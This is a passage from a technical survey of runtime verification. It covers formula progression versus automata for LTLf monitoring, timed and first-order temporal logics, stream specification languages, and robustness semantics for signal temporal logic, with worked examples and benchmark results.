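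For the earlier example X_w G a ∧ F b, the trace {a}, {a}, {a, b} gives:

| Snapshot | Value if the run ends | Remainder | Can the result change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | false | G a ∧ F b | yes, if b occurs and a always holds | currently violated |
| {a} | false | G a ∧ F b | yes, for the same reason | currently violated |
| {a, b} | true | G a | yes, if a fails | currently satisfied |

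The remainders correspond to states of the automaton for the same formula. G a ∧ F b corresponds to the state in which b has not occurred yet, and G a to the state in which it has. The monitor computes only the states that this trace visits.

### Recognising a settled formula

Progression alone can leave a formula that is equivalent to *true* or *false* but not written that way. After {a}, the formula F a becomes *true* ∨ F a, which propositional simplification reduces to *true*. The formula X X a ∧ X X ¬a is unsatisfiable from the start, but simplification reduces it to *false* only after two snapshots, when a ∧ ¬a remains. Roşu and Havelund therefore note that a monitor needs to run a validity checker after every event if it must report each violation immediately.

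Many practical formulas can be monitored without a prebuilt automaton. Consider a traffic light with the rule G (green → (¬red U yellow)), where each event shows one colour. A green event adds the obligation ¬red U yellow to the formula. A yellow event then removes it, while a red event turns the whole formula into *false* at the moment of the violation. Researchers used this kind of monitoring to test the controller of NASA's K9 rover, a C++ program of 35,000 lines. A test generator produced plans, together with formulas such as G (start → F succeed) for the actions in each plan, and the monitor checked the resulting executions against these formulas.

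Amjad and colleagues prove how progression relates to LTL3. A finite trace is a good prefix if and only if the remainder after it is true on every trace, and a bad prefix if and only if the remainder is false on every trace. Progression therefore never gives a wrong final verdict (soundness) and misses no verdict that LTL3 gives (completeness). Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof. Bauer and Falcone had stated the correspondence without proof in 2016, but they required the remainder to be literally *true* or *false*. Their version fails for X a ∨ X ¬a unless the simplifier recognises every tautology.

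The theorem specifies what the simplifier must recognise but not how. One complete procedure applies the Büchi automaton check from the LTL3 construction to every remainder, but this means repeatedly doing, during the run, the work that progression was supposed to avoid. An incomplete simplifier that needs less computation never gives a wrong final verdict, but it gives some verdicts late or not at all.

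### How large the remainder can grow

The rules for U and R copy the formula and also progress its parts, so a single step can double its size. Without simplification, the formula after n snapshots is at most 2^n times its original size. Simplifying after each step usually keeps the remainder manageable, but Roşu and Havelund show that for some formulas the remainder's size is unavoidably exponential in the size of the original formula.

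With suitable simplification, each formula has only finitely many remainders, so a long run eventually repeats them. Winkler and colleagues therefore cache the results of satisfiability checks. Roşu and Havelund found that caching rewrites improved efficiency almost tenfold.

The number of possible remainders can be huge even when each one is small. Suppose a grant must follow every request after exactly 20 steps. The remainder then contains at most 20 pending obligations, one for each of the last 20 snapshots that contained a request. Any subset of those snapshots may have contained requests, so there are about a million possible remainders. A deterministic automaton needs a different state for each, while progression stores only the current one.

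### The 2026 comparison

Winkler and colleagues compared three monitors for LTLf: one that builds an automaton first, one that uses progression, and one that runs progression while a separate thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton if the thread finishes. Each case paired a formula with a trace and had a limit of 180 seconds for construction and monitoring together.

The process-mining cases came from public event logs. For each log, a program searched for rules that the recorded processes appeared to follow, such as "b comes after every a". The monitors checked the conjunction of these rules on up to 100 traces from the same log. The other cases came from 1,744 formulas of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, with up to three artificial traces of 500 snapshots for each formula.

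| Cases solved | Automata | Progression | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process mining (3,637) | 2,621 | 3,535 | 3,577 |
| Synthesis competition (4,471) | about 3,500 | 3,710 | at least 4,420 |

The competition figures for automata and for the parallel monitor follow from the overlaps between methods that Winkler and colleagues report. The automata in those figures come from Lydia, a library for translating LTLf formulas. Lydia and Spot solved the same number of process-mining cases.

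Where both methods succeeded, automata were about twice as fast on average. When the automaton method failed, it almost always failed during construction. For formulas describing the game Nim, for example, construction timed out once the game's size parameter exceeded 8. Automata had no advantage on any competition formula with a size above about 1,000 or more than about 80 different propositions.

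Progression had a different weakness. Whenever it timed out and the automaton did not, the final verdict was permanent. Reaching such a verdict requires the satisfiability checker to prove that no suitable continuation exists, which is harder for its method than finding one. This matters because a permanent violation is the verdict that most urgently needs a response.

The process-mining result is narrower than one would expect from 3,637 cases. If an automaton is too large to build, all the traces for that formula fail together, so progression's lead of 914 cases may come from as few as ten specifications. The traces also come from the logs that supplied the rules, so most of them probably comply, which would leave progression few permanent violations to prove. The two methods are closer and more complementary on the competition formulas. Progression solved 966 cases that Lydia's automata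 did not, and the automata solved about 750 that progression did not, which explains why running both did so well.

### Formulas with arithmetic

*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with linear constraints on numerical variables. A constraint can compare a variable's current value x with its next value x′. For example, G (x′ > x) ∧ F (x = 2) requires x to keep increasing and to equal 2 at some point. If x is 0 and then 3, the formula is permanently violated, because x cannot decrease to 2.

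An automaton that treats x′ > x and x = 2 as unrelated propositions misses this and reports "currently violated". Progression inserts the observed values into the formula. After x = 3, the remaining formula is (x > 3) ∧ G (x′ > x) ∧ F (x = 2), and a satisfiability checker that supports arithmetic can show that it is unsatisfiable. The automata-based method adds a graph that records how the constraints limit the variables, but this graph can be infinite, and then the construction never finishes.

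No algorithm can correctly monitor all arithmetic formulas. Such an algorithm could decide whether any arithmetic formula φ is satisfiable, because after one arbitrary snapshot, X φ is permanently violated exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. But satisfiability is undecidable for arithmetic formulas. Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always terminates for some restricted classes, including formulas whose constraints only compare rational variables with each other or with constants, such as "The temperature never rises and never exceeds 30."

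In the experiment, progression solved 32 of 36 cases, including all 19 that the automata-based method solved. It was always faster, taking 28% of the time on average. The sample is small, with 18 problems that each have an integer and a real-number version. The advantage is still plausible, because progression only has to reason about the values that actually occurred.

### Choosing a method

Past-time monitoring is the obvious choice for a safety rule that engineers can naturally state in terms of the past, especially on a small device, because it uses a fixed amount of memory and does a bounded amount of work per snapshot. A monitor that must also detect conflicts between rules before they take effect needs one of the other methods.

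A prebuilt automaton is preferable when the formula is small enough and the monitor will check many runs. Winkler and colleagues understate this advantage because they counted the construction time again for every trace. They also measured total time, while the operator of a live system may care more about the longest delay at any one snapshot. An automaton takes only one transition per snapshot, whereas progression may make the system wait for a long satisfiability check.

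Progression suits large conjunctions, formulas with arithmetic and specifications that change often. It can also report the state of each conjunct separately, showing the operator which of several dozen rules a process has broken, but the overall verdict must still come from the whole conjunction. For formulas without arithmetic, running both methods in parallel is a sensible default if it is unclear in advance whether the automaton will be small enough. On average, the parallel monitor was about 20% faster than progression alone.

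Winkler and colleagues suggest keeping the cached results from one trace to the next. A progression monitor that did so would gradually build the part of the automaton that real runs visit.

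## How do monitors handle deadlines and data?

The rule "every request is granted within 5 time units" depends on when events occur, and the rule "only the user who logged in may open a file" depends on the names in the events. Snapshots built from a fixed list of yes-or-no propositions record neither times nor names, so both kinds of rule need a richer logic and a monitor with more memory.

### Operators with time intervals

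Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL. Its formulas describe timed traces, in which every event has a timestamp, such as (request, 0), (grant, 4). The formula φ U_I ψ means φ U ψ with the added condition that the time from the current event to the one where ψ holds lies in the interval I. F_I and G_I follow from it as in LTL, and an operator without an interval has no time limit. The request rule becomes

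G (request → F_[0,5] grant).

A monitor for this rule has to remember requests that are still waiting. How much it must store depends on the interval. With [0,5], a grant answers every request of the last five time units, so the monitor needs only the timestamp of the oldest waiting request. If grants must come at least 2 and at most 5 time units after the request, a grant may be too early for some requests and in time for others. The monitor then has to keep their timestamps apart:

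| Time | Event | Oldest request waiting under [0,5] | Requests waiting under [2,5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | request | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | request | 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4 | grant | none | 3 |
| 9 | request | 9 | violation |

The grant at time 4 comes one time unit after the third request, which is too early. That request needed another grant between times 5 and 8, and none came.

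If at most ten requests arrive per time unit, about 50 can be waiting at once under [2,5]. Without a limit on the event rate, the memory needed is also unlimited, because any number of requests can arrive in a short time. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, note that bounded response rules need unbounded memory in general, but not when the interval includes 0. They mention "bounded variability", a limit on how often events occur, as a realistic assumption that removes the problem.

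Small monitors are easier to build when time is measured in discrete ticks. In *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013) translate past-time MTL over discrete time into hardware blocks. The running time for the most general operator they consider, *since* with a time bound, grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the current time and of the operator's bounds.

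### Clocks that predict the next event

Satisfiability is undecidable for MTL, as it is for formulas with arithmetic, so no algorithm can give the earliest possible verdict for every MTL formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart avoid this problem in *Monitoring of real-time properties* by using a less expressive logic, timed LTL (TLTL). They extend the three verdicts of LTL3 to TLTL, and their monitors still report every violation as early as possible.

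TLTL has two clocks for each kind of event. A recording clock gives the time since the last such event, and a predicting clock gives the time until the next one. A formula can require either clock's value to lie in an interval. The request rule requires the predicting clock for *grant* to be at most 5 at every request.

Recording clocks are easy to run online, because the monitor resets the clock each time its event occurs and then lets it advance. The value of a predicting clock is unknown until its event occurs, but an ordinary run of the automaton would need the correct value from the start. Bauer and colleagues therefore store an interval of possible values. The interval starts as [0,∞), moves towards 0 as time passes, and shrinks whenever the formula adds a constraint. When the event occurs, the interval must contain 0. Bauer and colleagues prove that the automaton has an accepting run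 on a timed trace exactly when it has one that uses these intervals.

Suppose the next grant must come between 2 and 5 time units after each request. On the trace above, the first request sets the interval to [2,5]. By time 1 it has moved to [1,4], and the second request narrows it to [2,4]. By time 3 it has moved to [0,2], and the third request leaves only the value 2. The next grant must therefore come at time 5, so the grant at time 4 breaks the rule.

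The MTL monitor reported the violation only after time 8 because F_[2,5] grant allows an early grant if another follows within the required window. The predicting clock instead constrains the very next grant, which is also why one interval can replace the list of waiting requests.

Clocks complicate the check for whether a state still has an accepting run. Bauer and colleagues give an automaton that reads *a*, then *b* at least 2 time units later, and then loops on *a* as long as the previous *a* was at most 1 time unit ago. No run can take the loop, because the previous *a* is already at least 2 time units old when the automaton gets there. A check that ignored clock values would miss this, so the check must consider states together with clock values. There are infinitely many such combinations, so the construction groups them into finitely many regions whose members allow the same sequences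 of events. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the formula and with its largest time constant.

The resulting monitor tracks every possible combination of state and intervals during execution and uses a table to check whether an accepting run is still possible from each. Unlike the LTL3 monitor, it has no single deterministic automaton. In this paper, Bauer and colleagues implemented only the untimed construction, so they report no measurements for timed formulas.

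A monitor that checks its clock only when an event arrives cannot detect a missed deadline until the next event. To avoid this delay, it can compute the latest time by which some event must occur and set a timer. For the rule with [2,5] in the table, a timer would let an MTL monitor raise the alarm just after time 8 rather than at time 9. The monitor can also detect a frozen server this way, provided that the monitor's own clock keeps running.

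### Which timed rules can a monitor settle?

Amara and colleagues keep MTL but do not require monitors to reach a verdict as early as possible. Their compiler translates every formula into a sound monitor, which may report late or not at all, and they then ask when the monitor is complete. They call a formula violation monitorable if it has a sound monitor that is complete for violations, and satisfaction monitorable if it has one that is complete for satisfactions. These definitions apply the partial monitorability of Aceto and colleagues to timed traces.

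Their test counts the negations above each until operator that has no upper time limit. The formula is satisfaction monitorable if every count is even and violation monitorable if every count is odd. Untils with a bounded interval don't affect the result, and neither does the next operator, which MTL can express as *false* U φ when "until" refers only to later events. If the formula has no other untils, a monitor can report every satisfaction and every violation.

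To apply the test, one has to write out the abbreviations, so that F adds no negation above its until and G adds one. The request rule becomes

¬(*true* U (request ∧ ¬(*true* U_[0,5] grant))).

| Formula | Negations above each unbounded until | What a monitor can report |
|---|---|---|
| F (reset ∧ G_[0,1] ¬error) | 0 | every satisfaction |
| G (request → F_[0,5] grant) | 1 | every violation |
| F_[5,8] grant | no unbounded until | every satisfaction and every violation |
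| G (request → F grant) | 1 and 2 | neither |

For the first formula, the monitor waits for a reset followed by one time unit without an error. It can never report a violation, because a later reset could still succeed no matter how many have failed. For the third formula, the monitor reports satisfaction when a grant occurs between times 5 and 8, measured from the first event, and reports a violation if time 8 passes without such a grant.

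These verdicts rely on the assumption that time eventually passes every bound in every infinite trace. Otherwise, infinitely many events could occur before the deadline, each after half of the remaining time had elapsed, and the deadline would never pass.

Like the syntactic test for safety, this test depends on how the engineer writes the formula. The formula (p U q) ∨ G p fails because its first unbounded until is under no negation and the one implicit in G p is under one, but the equivalent formula ¬(¬q U (¬p ∧ ¬q)) passes. Amara and colleagues state their maximality results for a more expressive logic into which they translate MTL. They do not claim that their fragments of MTL are the largest possible.

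The test counts negations instead of moving them inwards because an LTL equivalence fails when operators have intervals. In LTL, ¬(φ U ψ) is equivalent to G ¬ψ ∨ (¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)). With an interval, (a ∨ b) U_[1,2] b is false on a trace that starts with (c, 0), (b, 1), because the first event is neither *a* nor *b*. But the formula that the equivalence gives as its negation is also false, because a *b* occurs in the interval and the *c* lies outside it. Amara and colleagues had used this equivalence in an earlier version of their work, and they replaced the translation that depended on it.

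A deadline does not make every violation detectable in finite time if an unbounded obligation remains inside it. In G (c → F_[2,5] (b ∧ F c)), every *c* must be followed by a *b* within the interval and then eventually by another *c*. If the *b* arrives in time but no further *c* follows, the run violates the formula but has no bad prefix. The formula still counts as monitorable under the definition that forbids ugly prefixes, which Grosen and colleagues use for timed properties, because a future *c* could still be followed by a missed deadline. The disagreement over untimed monitorability therefore applies unchanged to timed properties.

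### Rules about users, files and amounts

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds event parameters and quantifiers to MTL. The following rule requires every access to come at most 10 time units after a login by the same user:

G ∀u. (access(u) → once_[0,10] login(u)).

A propositional formula would need a separate pair of propositions for every user, which is impossible if new users can appear at any time. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives a monitoring method that allows quantifiers over infinite domains and any nesting of past operators and bounded future operators.

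*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, which implements the method for finite tables. It negates the condition and computes, for each time point, the table of values that satisfy the negation. These values are the violations, so the monitor reports who broke the rule as well as when.

Suppose Ann logs in at time 0 and Bob at time 4, and both access the system at time 12. The monitor works from the smallest subformulas upwards:

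| Subformula | Table at time 12 |
|---|---|
| access(u) | Ann, Bob |
| once_[0,10] login(u) | Bob |
| access(u) ∧ ¬ once_[0,10] login(u) | Ann |

Each logical operator corresponds to a database operation. Conjunction joins two tables on their shared variables, disjunction forms their union, and an existential quantifier removes a column. A negated conjunct removes the matching rows, as in the last line. For *once* and *since*, the monitor in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) keeps a list of timestamped tables. At each step it drops the tables that are too old, removes the rows that no longer satisfy the left side of *since*, and appends a new table.

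The list grows with the number of time points in the interval, and the tables grow with the data. Under an extra restriction, the 2008 paper bounds the memory by a polynomial in the number of data values that have appeared so far, so the bound can keep growing. If a login never expired, the monitor would have to remember every user who had ever logged in, whereas a propositional past-time monitor needs one bit per temporal operator.

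The tables also have to be finite. Suppose the formula p(x) → q(x, y) must hold for all x and y. It has infinitely many violations as soon as p holds for some x, because q can hold for only finitely many y. Basin and colleagues therefore accept only formulas built by rules that guarantee finite tables. These rules also exclude some formulas whose tables would be finite, but an engineer can often rewrite such formulas into an accepted form.

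Future operators need an upper time limit for a similar reason. An unbounded F might make the monitor wait forever, whereas with F_[0,5] grant(u) it can complete the table for time 0 once time 5 has passed. Even a bounded operator delays the output, and the delays of nested operators can add up.

The 2015 paper omits future operators to simplify the presentation and adds sums, averages and other aggregates. One example rule forbids a user from withdrawing more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The straightforward formula for this rule can undercount, because tables do not record duplicates. If Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5 and another 3 at time 8, the formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15, unless the engineer adds the timestamp to each entry. In the paper's tests, the prototype was faster than the database system PostgreSQL and slower than the stream-processing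 tool STREAM, but within the same order of magnitude as STREAM.

### A verified monitor and a different kind of table

An algorithm with this many cases is easy to implement wrongly. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) presents VeriMon, a monitor proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The executable program comes from the verified formalization, so the proof covers much more than a construction on paper. When the researchers compared outputs on the same inputs, they found discrepancies in two unverified monitors. The verified algorithm is a simplified variant of MonPoly's (Schneider and Traytel, *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, 2019). VeriMon is therefore valuable as a reference for testing faster tools, even where engineers prefer to deploy one of those.

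DejaVu removes the restriction to finite tables by storing relations as binary decision diagrams. These graphs test the encoded values one bit at a time, end in "true" or "false", and store identical parts only once. Swapping "true" and "false" gives the complement of the relation, so "every user except Ann" takes no more space than "Ann", even though it describes infinitely many users. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) explains that DejaVu therefore needs no syntactic restriction to guarantee finite results, but that it supports only past operators. The paper also notes that the performance of using finite tables and using diagrams is hard to compare in general.

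### Streams that compute values

Stream languages let a monitor compute values, such as the number of waiting requests, as well as check whether a rule holds. In Lola, one such language, a specification consists of equations that define output streams from input streams. The notation s[−1|0] means the previous value of the stream s, or 0 if there is none.

*Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (2023) gives the example of a running sum that a second stream can reset. The same pattern counts the requests since the last grant. If *request* is 1 at a request and 0 otherwise, the equations are:

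- waiting = if grant then 0 else waiting[−1|0] + request
- peak = max(peak[−1|0], waiting)

A verdict is a Boolean stream, such as *waiting* > 10. Similar equations can define a stream, *peak*, that records the longest wait so far, which an engineer can use to choose a deadline. For three requests, a grant and another request, *waiting* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, and *peak* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 3, 3.

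Offsets can also point forwards. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) describes a graph of the dependencies between streams, with the offsets as weights. An equation such as s = s + 1 has no solution, because the stream depends on its own current value. If each value of a stream depends on the next one, the monitor may have to wait until the trace ends. A fixed offset of +3 delays the output by only three steps. Limiting how far a stream can look ahead plays the same role as the restriction to bounded future operators in MFOTL.

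*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) adds an assumption stream, which is true by definition. Engineers can use this stream to state background knowledge about the system so that the monitor can draw more precise conclusions.

Lola is synchronous, so all its streams have a value at every step, but sensors rarely report at the same time. TeSSLa works on independent streams with their own timestamps, and *TeSSLa* (2018) proves that the language is suitable for online monitoring. RTLola is for monitoring cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Correct RTLola specifications are difficult to write, so *Leveraging Static Analysis* (2023) describes a web-based editor that analyses them before they run.

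That difficulty comes with the added freedom. An MTL formula specifies what must hold, and the generator handles the bookkeeping. Someone writing a stream specification has to define much of that bookkeeping, including the default values at the start. Stream languages can also be weaker than MFOTL at relating data. In their 2015 comparison, Basin and colleagues noted that Lola could aggregate over events but could not group them, for instance to keep a separate total for each user.

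## How does a monitor measure the margin to violation?

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a car that stays just below a speed limit from one that stays far below it. The difference matters in physical systems because sensors are imprecise and a small disturbance can push a value over its limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) therefore has a second semantics that gives each formula a number, called its robustness, instead of a truth value. Robustness is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it.

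### From thresholds to margins

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 to monitor signals with real-number values, such as speeds and temperatures. Its atomic formulas, called predicates, compare a function of the signal with zero. For example, "the speed v is at most 10" becomes 10 − v ≥ 0. Boolean operators and the time-bounded operators of MTL combine predicates into larger formulas. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, give the example

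G_[0,100] ((T > 100) → F_[0,5] (T < 90)),

which requires that whenever the temperature exceeds 100 degrees during the next 100 minutes, it falls below 90 within five minutes.

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2009) developed a robustness semantics for temporal logic over continuous-time signals, and Alexandre Donzé and Maler (2010) developed one for STL. If ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t, the rules are:

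| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 or f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)), the signed distance to the threshold |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G_I φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in t + I |
| F_I φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in t + I |
| φ U_I ψ | the maximum, over all t′ in t + I, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

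Here t + I is the interval I shifted by t. In continuous time a smallest or largest value may not exist, so the exact definitions use infimum and supremum.

Suppose a car's speed must be at most 10 metres per second at each of four samples, and the sampled speeds are 7, 9, 8.5 and 9.6. The margins are 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.4. The formula's robustness is the smallest of these, 0.4.

The until operator needs one more step. Suppose the speed must stay at or below 10 until the brake pressure reaches 4 bar, and the pressures at the same four samples are 1, 3, 6 and 5.

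| Sample | Speed margin | Pressure margin | Smallest speed margin before this sample | Smaller of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 | none | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robustness is 1, the largest value in the last column. The speed margin of 0.4 has no effect because the pressure had already reached 4 bar by then.

### What the number guarantees

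A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of zero doesn't determine whether the formula holds. At a speed of exactly 10, the predicates v < 10 and v ≤ 10 both have robustness 0, but the first is false and the second is true. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) counts zero as satisfaction, but then a formula and its negation can both hold. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids this contradiction by treating zero as inconclusive.

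The second guarantee is that an error in the signal cannot change the verdict if it changes every predicate's margin by less than the absolute value of the robustness. This holds because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its arguments, and negation only reverses the sign. In the speed example, the car satisfies the rule even if every reading is wrong by up to 0.39.

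*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states that robustness is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most a constant times the largest change in the signal. The constant depends on the predicates. It is 1 for 10 − v ≥ 0 and 2 for the equivalent predicate 20 − 2v ≥ 0. When the first predicate gives a robustness of 0.4, the second gives 0.8, so the tolerable error in v is 0.4 with either one.

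The actual tolerance can be larger than the robustness. The formula (v ≤ 5) ∨ (v ≥ 5) holds at every speed v, but its robustness at speed 6 is only 1. The guarantee covers errors in values but not in timing. If the speed must be at most 10 from time 5 onwards and it drops from 12 to 8 exactly at time 5, the robustness is 2, yet delaying the drop by a millisecond would violate the requirement.

### Computing robustness from a recorded signal

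The offline algorithm that Donzé, Thomas Ferrère and Maler published in 2013 starts with the predicates and works upwards through the formula. For each subformula, it computes a signal that gives the subformula's robustness at every time. Boolean operators combine two such signals point by point. For G with a bounded interval, the algorithm takes the minimum over a window that slides along the signal, and for F it takes the maximum.

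Searching the whole window again at each step would take too long when windows are large. The algorithm instead uses a method by Daniel Lemire, which keeps a short list of candidates. For a minimum, each new value removes all larger or equal values from the end of the list, since they will leave the window earlier and can never be the minimum again. The first value in the list is always the current minimum, and the algorithm drops it once it has left the window. With the four speed margins and a window of three samples, the list develops as follows:

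| New margin | Candidates kept | Minimum of the last three margins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | window not full |
| 1 | 1 | window not full |
| 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each value enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the total work is proportional to the number of samples, regardless of the window's length.

The until operator is not a simple sliding window, but the algorithm can rewrite it. If time bounds start at a and end at b, then φ U_[a,b] ψ is equivalent to

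F_[a,b] ψ ∧ (φ U_[a,∞) ψ).

Suppose ψ holds at some time inside the bounds, and φ holds up to some later time outside them at which ψ holds again. Then φ also holds up to the earlier time, so the earlier time satisfies the original formula. The same argument works for margins, because both sides have the same robustness. The algorithm can compute the first conjunct with a sliding window and the second with one backward pass through the signal.

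### Bounds while the signal is still arriving

An online monitor has only part of the signal. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute an interval that contains every robustness value the complete signal could still have. A predicate at an observed time contributes its exact margin, and a predicate at a future time contributes the full range of physically possible margins. The monitor then applies the usual rules for each operator to the lower and upper ends separately.

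If the car's speed always lies between 0 and 15, an unknown sample has a margin between −5 and 10. For the rule that the speed is at most 10 for four samples, the intervals are:

| Speeds received | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 10 |
| 7 | −5 | 3 |
| 7, 9 | −5 | 1 |
| 7, 9, 8.5 | −5 | 1 |
| 7, 9, 8.5, 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After two samples, the highest possible result is 1, because the second margin is already 1, and the lowest is −5, because the car could still reach 15. The monitor reports satisfaction once the lower end of this range is positive and violation once the upper end is negative. Deshmukh and colleagues relate these tests to two views of unfinished traces. The formula is false in the weak view if the upper end is negative, and true in the strong view if the lower end is positive.

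They also claim that applying the rules to each operator in turn always gives the exact interval of achievable values, but this fails when the same unknown value affects the formula twice. Suppose one rule requires the next speed to be at most 4 and another requires it to be at least 6. At any speed, at least one of the two margins is −1 or lower, so the conjunction must fail. But taken separately, the margins can be as high as 4 and 9, so the calculated upper end of the interval is 4, and the monitor doesn't report the violation until the next sample arrives. The interval always contains the true value, so the monitor's verdicts can be late but not wrong. Computing LTL3 verdicts from subformulas has the same problem.

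The algorithm stores a queue of intervals for each subformula so that it doesn't have to recompute everything at each sample. Each queue covers only the times that can still affect the result. For G_[0,a] (¬(y > 0) ∨ F_[b,c] (x > 0)), the algorithm needs y from time 0 to a and x from time b to a + c. A new sample changes only the queues that depend on it. The sliding-window method still works, with one list of candidates for the lower ends of the intervals and another for the upper ends.

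### What early verdicts save

An early verdict can save hours when the signal comes from a slow simulation. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a diesel engine model that ran about five times slower than real time. Running 1,000 simulations to the end took 33.4 hours. For one rule that limited overshoot, the monitor stopped 801 of them early and reduced the total to 26.2 hours. When the parameters allowed no simulation to end early, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the total time.

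The second test used CPSGrader, a program that grades students' robot controllers in simulation. The largest saving was 24%. The researchers describe savings above 10% in a majority of cases, but their tables show savings that large for only six of the 14 rules in the two tests. For one grading rule, the monitor's calculations took about 25 minutes and saved about six minutes of simulation. The benefit depends on how soon runs tend to fail and how slow the simulator is.

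Thomsen and colleagues measured the cost of intervals in a newer tool, *MSTLO*, which monitors a formula at every time step rather than only from the start of the run. One test formula required that, throughout the next 1,000 seconds, a signal above 0.5 falls below 0 within 100 seconds. On a laptop, the average time per sample depended heavily on the output:

| Output | When available | Microseconds per sample |
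|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | after the whole time horizon has passed | 0.29 |
| True or false | as soon as the monitor can decide | 0.27 |
| Robustness interval | after every sample | 469 |

When many verdicts are pending, each new sample can narrow many intervals. Thomsen and colleagues also found that overlapping intervals prevented the sliding-window method from discarding many candidates. Their implementation may account for part of the computation time, since Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the two ends of each interval separately. At 469 microseconds per sample, the monitor can still process about 2,000 samples per second. But an engineer who needs early alarms and not the margin can get them with a tiny fraction of that computation time.

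The Python version of *MSTLO* was at least ten times as fast as the discrete-time monitor in RTAMT, an established Python library, when both calculated exact robustness. The researchers attribute part of this difference to RTAMT's greater use of Python.

Formulas without time limits cause another problem. G F (x > 0) can always gain or lose its margin later, so its interval never narrows. Deshmukh and colleagues instead evaluate some such formulas on the samples received so far, and show that one or two stored numbers are enough. For G (φ ∨ F ψ), where φ and ψ are predicates, the monitor stores one number T. If the new margins are p for φ and q for ψ, it replaces T with

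max(q, min(p, T)).

For G F φ, the monitor needs no memory, because the result is the margin of φ at the latest sample. For a flashing light, the result changes sign with every flash, a drawback it shares with RV-LTL's provisional verdict.

A monitor can give the exact robustness of a past-time formula immediately because, as *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) notes, such formulas need no prediction of future samples. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) automatically converts formulas with bounded response times into past-time formulas, though the monitor must still wait for the response. The paper also provides the first robustness semantics for signal first-order logic, which can express real-time properties that STL cannot.

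### What happens after the first violation?

The ends of a robustness interval can only move towards each other. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a vehicle's speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed exceeds 10 at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the upper end of the interval falls to −5. The speed is back within the limit at time 35, then exceeds it again from time 40 to 45. The upper end stays at −5 throughout, so the monitor shows the operator neither the recovery nor the second violation.

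An older remedy resets the monitor after a violation, which makes the second violation visible but still doesn't show how severe the violation is at each moment. Zhang and colleagues determine whether the current sample contributes to a violation and how much its value would have to change to reverse that result. They call this amount of change the violation causation distance. For the speed rule, it is the current margin, so it becomes positive again at time 35.

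The calculation is more useful for nested formulas. Consider the rule

G_[0,100] (v > 10 → F_[0,5] (a < 0)),

which requires the vehicle to start slowing down within five time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. In the paper's example, the speed exceeds 10 at time 20 and the acceleration *a* stays positive until time 30. The violation becomes certain at time 25. At time 30, the violation has two sets of causes: the speeds from time 20 to 25, each of which required a response, and the accelerations from time 20 to 30, none of which provided one. The causation distance is −3. By time 35 the vehicle is slowing down, the current sample no longer contributes to a violation, and the distance is 5.

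Causation distances preserve all the information in the robustness interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that the interval's upper end equals the smallest violation causation distance so far. The lower end equals the largest value so far of a corresponding distance for satisfaction.

In simulations of a Toyota fuel controller and an automatic transmission, the new monitor took only 2% to 3% longer than the interval monitor for two of the four rules. For the other two, it took nearly twice as long, up to 81 milliseconds per run. Since each run took about a second in total, the extra time hardly matters in simulation. These measurements do not show whether the monitor would be fast enough on a small processor in a vehicle.

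A causation monitor would suit a driver's warning light better than a robustness interval would, because the light could turn off once the danger has passed. The interval is the right output for deciding whether the whole run has satisfied its specification, since a recovery does not undo a violation.

### Predicting the rest of the run

The interval after two speed samples is wide because it allows for the car jumping from 9 to 15 in one step. A predictive monitor instead estimates what the car will probably do. That estimate may be wrong, so the monitor needs a reliable measure of the estimate's error.

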